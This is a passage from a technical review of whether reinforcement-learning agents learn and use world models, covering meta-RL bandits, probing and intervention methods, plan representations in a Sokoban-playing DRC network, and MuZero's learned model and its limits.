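The agents so far had to work out where they were in an environment, but in meta-reinforcement learning they also have to work out which environment they are in. Researchers train a recurrent network on many related tasks and give it its previous action and reward as inputs. They freeze the weights after training, so any further learning must take place in the hidden state, which changes from step to step.

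A two-armed bandit is a simple case. The agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and each choice either wins or loses. Suppose the better arm wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the arms swap roles with probability 0.05 after each trial. An ideal agent tracks the probability that left is currently better, starting from 0.5:

| Trial | Choice | Outcome | Probability that left is better on the next trial |
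|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Win | 0.86 |
| 2 | Left | Win | 0.93 |
| 3 | Left | Loss | 0.60 |
| 4 | Left | Loss | 0.18 |

The agent stays with left after one loss and switches after two. By then it estimates that right wins about 76% of the time, although it has never tried that arm. An ordinary Q-learning agent with one stored value per arm would have learned nothing about right. The ideal agent's estimate uses the facts that one arm is always good and the other bad, and that they sometimes swap. If they never swapped, two wins and two losses on left would bring the probability that right is the good arm back to 0.5.

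The rules that hold in every episode can shape a meta-trained network's weights, while its hidden state can track the current episode. The training algorithm uses only rewards, but the behaviour it produces can depend on a regularity of the environment that can't be inferred from any single reward.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested this on bandits whose chances of winning stayed fixed within an episode. They trained a 48-unit LSTM on 20,000 episodes of 100 trials, using an actor-critic policy gradient method. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new bandits than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the optimal method. This result is for the best 5 of 100 training settings. When they removed the previous reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

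Their later paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), proposes that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way. One simulation used a bandit that alternated between stable periods and periods of frequent change. Like people in the original experiment, the network reacted more strongly to each outcome when the bandit changed often. Its effective learning rate within an episode was thousands of times higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights, and 37% of its units tracked how changeable the environment was.

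Wang and colleagues also trained such a network on the two-step task. Model-free training produced the model-based pattern of choices, a result that Jensen lists among the neuroscientific findings their theory explains. But the network, like the latent-state agent of Akam and colleagues, may only have tracked which state currently led to reward, much as in the switching bandit.

### When adding a prediction loss helps

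*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent network followed by a narrow layer. The first kind was trained entirely on reward. In the second, the recurrent network and narrow layer learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and reward trained a separate policy on top of them. The tasks included fixed and changing bandits, versions of the tiger task, and a cart with a hidden goal.

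On most of these tasks, both agents earned close to the best possible return. To compare their memories, the researchers trained one function to convert an agent's activity into the correct beliefs, and another to convert the beliefs back into activity. In the changing bandits and the tiger tasks, the agents differed most clearly in the conversion from beliefs to activity, which was less accurate for agents trained on reward alone.

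A reward-trained network may represent beliefs about its environment even when its activity can't be computed from those beliefs. In a bandit task whose reward probabilities never change, a win followed by a loss on the left arm gives the same belief as a loss followed by a win. If the network's activity differs between these cases, the belief isn't enough to determine the activity, though one can still compute the belief from the activity. The network may therefore keep details of the past that no longer matter along with the belief. These details make it harder to interpret, but it can still choose well.

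On two tasks, agents trained on reward alone did worse than agents trained with prediction losses as well. The first was the hardest version of the tiger task, with a moving tiger and unreliable hints. The second was an eleven-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount shows which arm is best. For example, a payment of 0.3 means that arm 3 pays 5. The agent trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use this information. The agent with prediction losses learned the optimal strategy.

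The eleventh arm illustrates why training on reward alone can work poorly. Remembering the 0.3 brings no reward until the network has learned that 0.3 means arm 3, which is difficult to learn if the network hasn't kept the number. A prediction loss trains the memory separately, because remembering 0.3 helps the agent predict arm 3's reward. The result does not rule out solving the task with reward alone, since more exploration or a different training setup might have been enough.

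Prediction also helped when conditions changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a moving tiger with hints that were right 70% of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The agent with prediction losses averaged a return of −15.9, close to the best possible, while the agent without them averaged −25.6. *When Does Reward Teach State?* had reported a similar advantage in unfamiliar conditions on some of its small tasks.

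### Which tasks lead networks to represent dynamics

Hidden information matters only if the network has no easier way to get it. Wijmans and colleagues repeated their floor-plan test with agents that had a depth camera, and the results were inconclusive. Floor plans produced from a trained agent's memory scored slightly lower on overlap than those from an untrained agent's memory (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on another measure of accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. It might also keep a simpler map, such as a list of connected places, which this test would miss.

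Variety in training also matters. When the researchers trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents took almost perfectly direct routes there but never reached the goal in a new building. The layout never changed, so training could store good routes in the weights. An outside observer might still recover much of that layout from the agents' behaviour, but the agents had not learned to map an unfamiliar building.

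Even when tasks vary, an agent may not get more reward by finding out which one it is in. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) used a bandit with one arm that always gave the same reward and another whose rewards were uncertain. Depending on how uncertain those rewards were, meta-trained networks either learned to explore or always chose the predictable arm. If the rewards are too noisy for the agent to learn much about them before the episode ends, ignoring them is the better strategy, and training on reward doesn't teach the network to estimate them.

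A limit on complexity can favour habits too. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) trained a system with two policies on a version of the two-step task and penalised one of them for complexity. The simpler policy showed the model-free pattern and the other showed the model-based one, as a later figure in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* illustrates. The task sometimes reversed its transitions, which would normally make a habit fail, but a cue signalled each reversal. A network could therefore have learned a separate habit for each cue.

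OpenAI Five's training had most of the features that make a network more likely to represent its environment's dynamics. Its networks were large and saw only part of the game, no two matches were alike, and information from earlier in a match could affect rewards much later. Reward therefore plausibly taught the networks a good deal about how the game unfolds, though probably less about parts of it that rarely affected who won. Raiman and colleagues' probes also predicted events further ahead as training went on. An untrained network's lingering activity cannot explain that improvement.

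## Whether a network uses the dynamics it represents

Raiman and colleagues could predict from OpenAI Five's hidden state that a tower would soon fall, but they did not change the activations to see whether the network's behaviour depended on that information. The most detailed tests of this kind have used agents that play Sokoban, where it is fairly clear what a plan would look like.

### What a linear probe measures

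A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, by multiplying a network's activations g by a list of weights and adding up the results:

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. Researchers record activations while the network runs and label them with the correct answers. They then adjust the probe's weights, leaving the network unchanged, until the probe's answers match the labels, and test the probe on new data.

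Suppose an agent in a corridor has two activations, and a probe for the direction of the reward has learned the weights (1, −1) for "up" and (−1, 1) for "down". If the activations are 0.9 and 0.2, the scores are 0.7 and −0.7, so the probe outputs "up".

A probe's high accuracy can come from what the probe itself has learned as well as from what the network represents. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained probes on a control task with random labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability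 research, notes that when selectivity is this low, one cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

### Conditions for a learned world model

Li and colleagues build their definition of a world model on probes. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera, and a network turns the images into commands for the motors. Let W be the room, α(W) the image, and f₁ the part of the network that computes some layer's activations from the image. Those activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

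g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

The function φ reduces the room to something simpler, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The function g is the probe, which has to read the same position from the activations. In practice the two sides only need to agree approximately.

To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. For example, counts of how often words occur together already contain a rough linear model of relationships like the one between a country and its capital, so a network trained on these counts did not necessarily learn that model.

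The training task can also make a world model trivial. If engineers train a network to output a robot's position, we should expect to find the position in the layer before the output. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could extract it from the output.

A learned and emergent model might still have no effect on the network's output. For example, half of a layer's activations could contain the floor plan while the rest of the network uses only the other half. Li and colleagues call a model "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network generated negative text when researchers held this neuron at 0 and positive text when they held it at 1.

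The definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, which remain for future work. A network could therefore satisfy it while being wrong about what happens next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated cart and pole. They added noise to a planner's transition model and left the representation of the state intact. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell.

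### Information that a network does not act on

Researchers often find information in parts of a network where it has no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image in patches, that had been trained to count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the patches that contained objects, but changing the activations there did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations for these patches did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them.

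The network may also use the information only later in the computation. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model represents its user's expertise. A probe could read the expertise best at layer 8, but changing the representation there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36.

Agents can fail to act on information that a probe finds, even when that information would help them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on small grids where they could see only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe predicted how good each move was, judged by the shortest route on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. Part of this gap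 may come from the probe, which could combine facts about the goal and the obstacles that the model never combined.

Intervening on activations is more informative than probing them, but a failed intervention is hard to interpret. In the corridor example, adding the probe's weights for "down" changes the activations from (0.9, 0.2) to (−0.1, 1.2), and the probe's output becomes "down". If the agent then turns round, it uses something the edit changed. If it keeps going up, it may still use the reward's position but get it from activations the probe doesn't use. Luo and colleagues found that pushing activations along a probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, while changes modelled on how activations naturally vary with an action's value influenced the models' choices more reliably.

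A successful intervention can also be misleading, since a large enough edit will disrupt almost any network. In good experiments, researchers therefore predict which new behaviour the edit should produce, and compare its effects with those of random edits of the same size.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is behind it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target stays there and makes the level unsolvable. Unlike the blind agents, a Sokoban agent sees the whole board, so it mainly has to work out what its moves will lead to.

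Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) for such tasks. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. To update the numbers for a square, a layer takes input from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Another connection passes summaries of the whole board to every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. The memory then carries over to the next move.

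Guez and colleagues trained DRC with an actor-critic method, a policy gradient method that also learns a value function. No part of the training required the network to predict the next board. After a billion steps, DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. An agent designed to simulate futures with a learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates dynamic programming solved 56%. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

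Waiting up to ten steps before the first move, which gave the network extra computation, improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a DRC agent sometimes creates such pauses for itself. Early in a level, it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Forcing it to wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of these early circles.

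Guez and colleagues took a behaviourist approach and measured planning by how well a network handled new situations, learned from little data and used extra time. Extra time could also help a network that does not plan, so other researchers then looked inside the network.

### Plans in the network's memory

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what form a plan might take. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square of the board, whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it again, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it again. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never.

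The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square itself. Larger probes also used the eight neighbouring squares. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board for comparison. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when a probe finds every case and has no false positives. For the four directions of future pushes, the larger probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 when they used the agent's memory and 0.40 to 0.42 when they used the board. The predictions from memory therefore depended on something the network had computed, as the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues requires.

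Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of the agent's next ten moves. Probes for this list did only slightly better when they used the agent's memory than when they used the board. The network apparently stores its plan as directions attached to places rather than as a sequence of moves. If the researchers had tested only for the sequence, they might have concluded that the network had no plan.

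Displayed as arrows on the board, the probe's answers mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the first route led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to the other side. Within a few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced the first one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the plan kept getting closer to what the agent later did. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the plans appeared.

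### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They intervened on the agent's memory by adding the probe's weights for "never" at the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

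In half of the 400 levels, the long route was a longer walk for the agent, and in the other half it was a longer push for a box. The success rates were:

| Layer changed | Longer walk | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push | Longer push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance of the short route can make the agent prefer the other one. Their results varied widely between the five sets of random weights, but the edits based on probes did better in every case. In the paper's illustrated examples, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route.

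These levels were simple and made for the experiment, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested their agent on difficult standard levels, changing one step of the plan at a time. Changing the predicted direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck.

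Another of their probes predicted which box the agent would push next, with a respectable F1 score of 0.74. But changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the agent's action as intended only 5.5% of the time. Facts decodable from the same network can therefore differ greatly in how much they affect behaviour, at least when researchers edit them in this way.

### Moves encoded in the weights

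Finding a plan that affects a network's actions does not show that the network uses a model of its environment. The arrows describe what the agent intends to do, and a network might produce them without representing what each move does. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in the network's weights.

Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, which form 32 channels, each a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that 59 stored parts of the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. One can therefore read the plan directly from the channels, without probes.

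To test this, they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so most of the gap remains when the number of channels is equal. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action as intended 86.3% of the time.

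The weights that connect these channels explain how the plan grows. In a row of open squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the network first activates "box right" on square 2. Pushing the box right from there would move it to square 3, so the weights pass the activation to square 3, then to square 4. Other weights work backward from the target. A box can reach square 6 from the left only if the agent pushes it right from square 5, so these weights activate "box right" on square 5 and then on square 4, where the two halves of the plan meet.

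Taufeeque and colleagues call these sets of weights plan extension kernels. The kernels for each direction shift activation in that direction, so together they encode how each push changes a box's position. This is part of a transition model, even though nobody trained the network to predict positions. Weaker kernels allow a route to turn. If several directions are active at the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

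The network also represents impossible moves. Walls produce negative activation, which stops a route from continuing through them. The kernels then carry the negative values back along the route, which weakens it and allows another route to replace it.

The researchers tested this in one large level by making the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had faded next to a negative square. Reversing the sign prevented the fading 85.1% of the time in channels that store moves more than about ten steps ahead. The rate was lower, at 48.9%, in channels for earlier moves, probably in part because negative values also have other functions there.

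The argument that this network uses a model therefore has two steps. The tests with walls show that information about which moves are possible affects the plan, and the edits to the channels show that the plan affects the agent's actions. A more direct test would edit a kernel to encode a false effect, such as a push that moves a box two squares, and check whether the agent planned and acted accordingly.

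### Planning or rules of thumb

One could still describe all this as a collection of learned heuristics. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign that the network assigned a value to each complete plan and chose the highest. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search explicitly. The later paper found that routes compete and suppress one another, but not by comparing path costs.

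In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Both were two squares short of the target, and the network chose the longer one. It seems to choose whichever route connects first or most strongly, rather than the shortest as such. It normally chooses short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete.

The procedure is still more than a habit. Breadth-first search, a standard planning algorithm, also finds short routes by reaching them first. More importantly, the network builds routes from single moves whose effects its weights encode, so it can assemble a route for a board it has never seen, which a stored response to familiar patterns could not easily do. The extension kernels also help to explain a failure on large boards, where the activation fades before a route is complete. The network had trained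 only on boards of 10 by 10 squares and could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

The network probably also uses heuristics, since moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation. The model they have found is incomplete and probably isn't the only thing that determines the agent's actions, but the network can still use it.

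### How far the Sokoban result extends

Sokoban and DRC suit each other unusually well. The game's rules are local, since a push moves a box by one square, and the network updates each square from its neighbours, so training can easily find weights that shift activation by one square. The network's memory is also laid out like the board, which makes the plan easy to recognise. In another type of network, a model might take a form that nobody thinks to look for, or training might produce no model at all.

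The result seems reliable within this architecture, because Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights. There is less evidence outside it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network without recurrence, and preliminary probing results for a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

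In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game with achievements. They changed one thing about a situation at a time and observed how the agent's value estimate responded. After long training, the estimates reflected what each achievement requires and what raises or lowers the player's health, so the agent had clearly learned something about the game's rules. But because this method changes only the input, not the activations, it cannot distinguish a network that predicts consequences from one that has learned which situations are valuable.

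The Sokoban agents are a counterexample to the claim that model-free training cannot produce a network that uses a model of its environment. They are also stronger evidence of model use than the theorems about recoverable models, which leave open what happens inside the agent. But they do not show how common such networks are. Researchers examined DRC because its behaviour already looked like planning, so it is not a representative sample of networks trained by model-free algorithms.

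## Whether model-based training guarantees a usable model

The Sokoban agents learned to use a model although their training algorithm was model-free. Conversely, a model-based algorithm can learn a model that is of little use outside familiar situations. The best-studied example is MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind. Its model does not have to predict what the agent will see.

### How MuZero learns its model

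MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible moves with a simulator of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three learned functions:

- The representation function turns past observations into a latent state.
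- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs its value and a policy.

Before each move, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and follows actions that have a high estimated value, that the policy gives a high probability, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the result and the prediction function evaluates that result. The search then updates the estimates along the path. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses among the actions according to how often the search visited each one.

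For training, the algorithm takes a stretch of real play and feeds the actions into the dynamics function for five steps. At each step k, it compares three predictions with their targets:

L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss compares the predicted reward r with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value v with z, which is the final result in a board game and, in Atari, the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The third compares the predicted policy p with π, the share of visits that the search gave to each action. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The loss does not require a latent state to match the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

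The model does not have to encode the rules of the game. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the later positions in its search. The search could therefore include illegal moves, but it rarely does, because the policy quickly learns to give a low probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games, and in Atari it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 games. In Go, its model worked in much longer searches than those used in training. With up to 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1, MuZero played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. But in Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations.

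### Why a model might leave things out

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a rationale for this design. An agent with limited capacity cannot model everything, so its model should capture only what planning needs. The paper formalizes this as value equivalence, which requires a model to produce the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

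Each additional policy or function narrows the choice of models. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 40,000 entries. If the model has to be right for ten independent functions and for policies that cover every action, it can still vary in up to 36,000 dimensions. With 100 such functions, only the true model meets the requirement.

On small tasks, Grimm and colleagues trained some models for value equivalence and others to predict the next state. They limited the capacity of both, then computed a policy from each model and tested it in the real environment. Policies from the value-equivalent models did better, especially when capacity was very limited.

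The disadvantage is that such a model may be wrong about anything outside the chosen set. Suppose an agent can go through a red door or a blue door. Each leads to a room with a coin worth 1, and the agent's policy is to pick up the coin. The room behind the red door also contains a locked chest worth 10, which the agent has never opened. A model that sends both doors to the same latent state gives the right values for this policy, and MuZero's loss would not penalise it. A model that had to predict images would need to distinguish the rooms, because they look different. If the agent later finds the key to the chest, it cannot use the first model to work out which door leads there until further training separates the rooms.

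In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove that a model is good enough for optimal planning if it gives the right values for every deterministic policy. Leaving out a single policy can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one. They also show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss lowers an upper bound on the error in these values, but MuZero's data come only from policies it has followed.

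### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar behaviour

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. To measure how reliable the model was, they compared the total reward it predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned in the real environment.

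The predictions were very accurate over one or two steps, but the error grew with the number of steps, even when the actions came from the agent's current policy. He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agent followed later. This seriously limits planning, since a search can hardly find a better policy if the model's predictions about that policy are wrong.

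To see the effect on planning, the researchers made MuZero's search rely on the model alone. They replaced the value estimates with random simulated play and had the search try all actions equally instead of favouring those the policy gave higher probability. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true dynamics. When the researchers restored the policy's guidance, planning with the learned model made a limited improvement on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout.

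The policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This may explain why the model appears to work so well in Go, where MuZero always searched with the policy's guidance. Still, the Go result is strong evidence that a value-equivalent model can support real planning, and He and colleagues trained their agents in much smaller projects.

Planning can fail even when the dynamics are correct. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every action. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator, apparently because the value estimates were unreliable for states the agent would not normally reach. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations.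 This made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern of results, so the value-equivalent loss is probably not the only cause.

### Models that predict well and plan badly

He and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict observations or latent states might generalise better. Much research in 2026 has examined models that predict latent states, often called latent world models. A planner typically gives such a model an image of the goal, tries many action sequences, and picks the one whose predicted final latent state is closest to the goal's.

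Accurate predictions are not enough to make a model usable for planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training compares predictions with what happened, while planning must rank possible futures, most of which never happen. Suppose plan A would end 2 metres from the goal and plan B 3 metres. A model that predicts 2.6 metres for A and 2.4 for B is off by only 0.6 each time, but it ranks the worse plan first. A model that predicts 4 and 5 is off by 2 each time but ranks the plans correctly.

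A planner can choose worse actions when it searches more. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a planner comparing thousands of action sequences tends to find those that the model's errors make look better than they are. These sequences may be nothing like the training data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a better indicator of whether a model is usable for planning. They measured how well one can infer an action from the change it causes in the latent state. If pushing left and pushing right cause the same change, a planner has no basis for choosing between them. Across three tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than prediction error did.

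Some of this evidence supports MuZero's approach. In *VPFlow* (2026), models trained to predict values planned better than models trained to predict latent states, even though their state predictions were less accurate. On one task, the state-predicting model's error fell almost to zero because its latent states had collapsed, and the agent never reached the goal. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the architecture had none of the usual protections against collapse.

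A bad plan can also come from a good model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studies LeWorldModel, a small latent world model, in an environment with two rooms. Its planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate predictions did best on the distant goals. The paper concludes that the model already contained what it needed and that the problem was the quantity the planner minimised.

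Distance to the goal in latent space can be a poor guide. A goal just behind a wall may look close even if the way round is long. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on longer predictions and also trained it to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Success on a task with a wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%.

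Other researchers replaced the learned dynamics with perfect ones. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planning with the real simulator still failed when the target lay beyond the planner's five-step horizon. In *IMWM* (2026), perfect dynamics barely helped because the search did not find the right actions within its budget.

An agent can also succeed with an unreliable model. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) finds that the scores two released models give to action sequences are informative but unreliable. The agents still succeeded, helped by a search that proposed the candidate sequences and by replanning after new observations. Whether a model is usable therefore depends on the planner and how often the agent can replan, as well as on the model's accuracy.

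### Acting without the search

MuZero can also play without search, by choosing the most probable action under its policy. This is possible because of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the results of a slower procedure, in this case the search. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. A search with 50 simulations visits A 10 times and B 40 times, because B turns out better a few moves later. The training target is then 20% for A and 80% for B. After enough updates, the policy chooses B in a single pass through the network.

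Hamrick and colleagues tested how much of its performance MuZero keeps this way. They trained versions that used deep search for different purposes, and compared them on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full algorithm gets 100%.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (only one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
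| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Once training was over, all versions except the last used only the policy to choose actions. Search was therefore most useful during training. After training, it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

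The label "model-based" accurately describes how this policy was trained, since a search with a learned model supplied its targets, but it doesn't describe how the policy works. An engineer could delete the dynamics function without changing any of the policy's moves. The remaining network may be a large collection of stored responses, like the habits that Daw, Gershman and colleagues thought a planner might train in the brain. It could also have learned to look ahead in its own layers, because that might be the easiest way to reproduce the search's choices in unfamiliar positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy has learned to "internalise the benefits of search", but either kind of network could play well without search.

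The network may also represent dynamics that it never uses. The representation function was trained partly on errors in predictions several steps ahead, so its latent states could contain information about what actions do. Testing this would require the same kinds of probes and interventions that researchers used on the Sokoban agents.

### Networks in the shape of a planner

Distillation removes the planner after training. Some researchers have instead built a planner into the network and trained the whole network with a model-free algorithm.

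*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network with value iteration built in. Value iteration is a standard algorithm that solves the Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly. On a grid, each round needs only the rewards and values of neighbouring squares, so a convolutional layer can do the calculation, using one set of weights per action as the transition probabilities. Taking the maximum over the actions gives each square's new value. After K rounds, the value of a goal has spread K squares. The network learns the weights and the map of rewards from its training signal, which can be reward alone.

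Tamar and colleagues trained such networks by reinforcement learning on random maps and tested them on new ones. On maps of 16 by 16 squares, these networks succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. On 8 by 8 maps the difference was small, 90.9% against 86.9%.

The model inside these networks uses the same transition weights on every square, so it cannot represent a wall that blocks a move in one place. In a similar network, trained on examples of shortest paths, the learned reward map gave obstacles a strongly negative reward. The planner avoided walls because of this penalty, not because the model ruled out moving into them. This usually works, but *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that value iteration networks do not fully learn to rule out impossible moves and often get stuck.

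*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network shaped like a search tree. TreeQN encodes the observation, applies a learned transition function for every possible action, and repeats this up to three levels deep. It predicts a reward for each branch and a value for each resulting state, then combines them into Q-values. Q-learning trains the entire network. ATreeC has the same structure but learns a policy with an actor-critic method.

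TreeQN outperformed ordinary deep Q-learning on a box-pushing task and in eight of nine Atari games. But its tree is hard to read as a plan, because the agent often did not go on to take the actions on the branch it had scored highest. Training the predicted rewards to match the real ones helped, but doing the same for the predicted latent states did not. The extra computation may have improved performance in some way other than planning.

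For these networks, the loss, the architecture and the computation can each need a different label. A value iteration network trained on reward has a model-free loss and a planner's architecture. Its reward maps suggest that it does plan, though with an inaccurate model. TreeQN also has a model-free loss and a planner's architecture, but it is unclear whether it plans. Farquhar and colleagues say that TreeQN can be viewed as a model-free method with an unusual network.

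The test used to classify MR.Q as model-free does not settle whether TreeQN is model-based. TreeQN's predicted rewards enter its Q-learning targets, but this makes it model-based only if the layers that predict them already count as a model and not just as part of a Q-network. Grimm and colleagues group value iteration networks, TreeQN and MuZero together because all three can be seen as learning value-equivalent models.

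Structuring a network like a planner also doesn't guarantee better planning. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, ATreeC solved 57% of the Sokoban levels, far fewer than DRC. In a 32 by 32 gridworld, a value iteration network learned fastest, solving 80% of maps after a million steps compared with DRC's 30%. After ten million steps, DRC solved 99% and the value iteration network 97%.

### Training labels and model use compared

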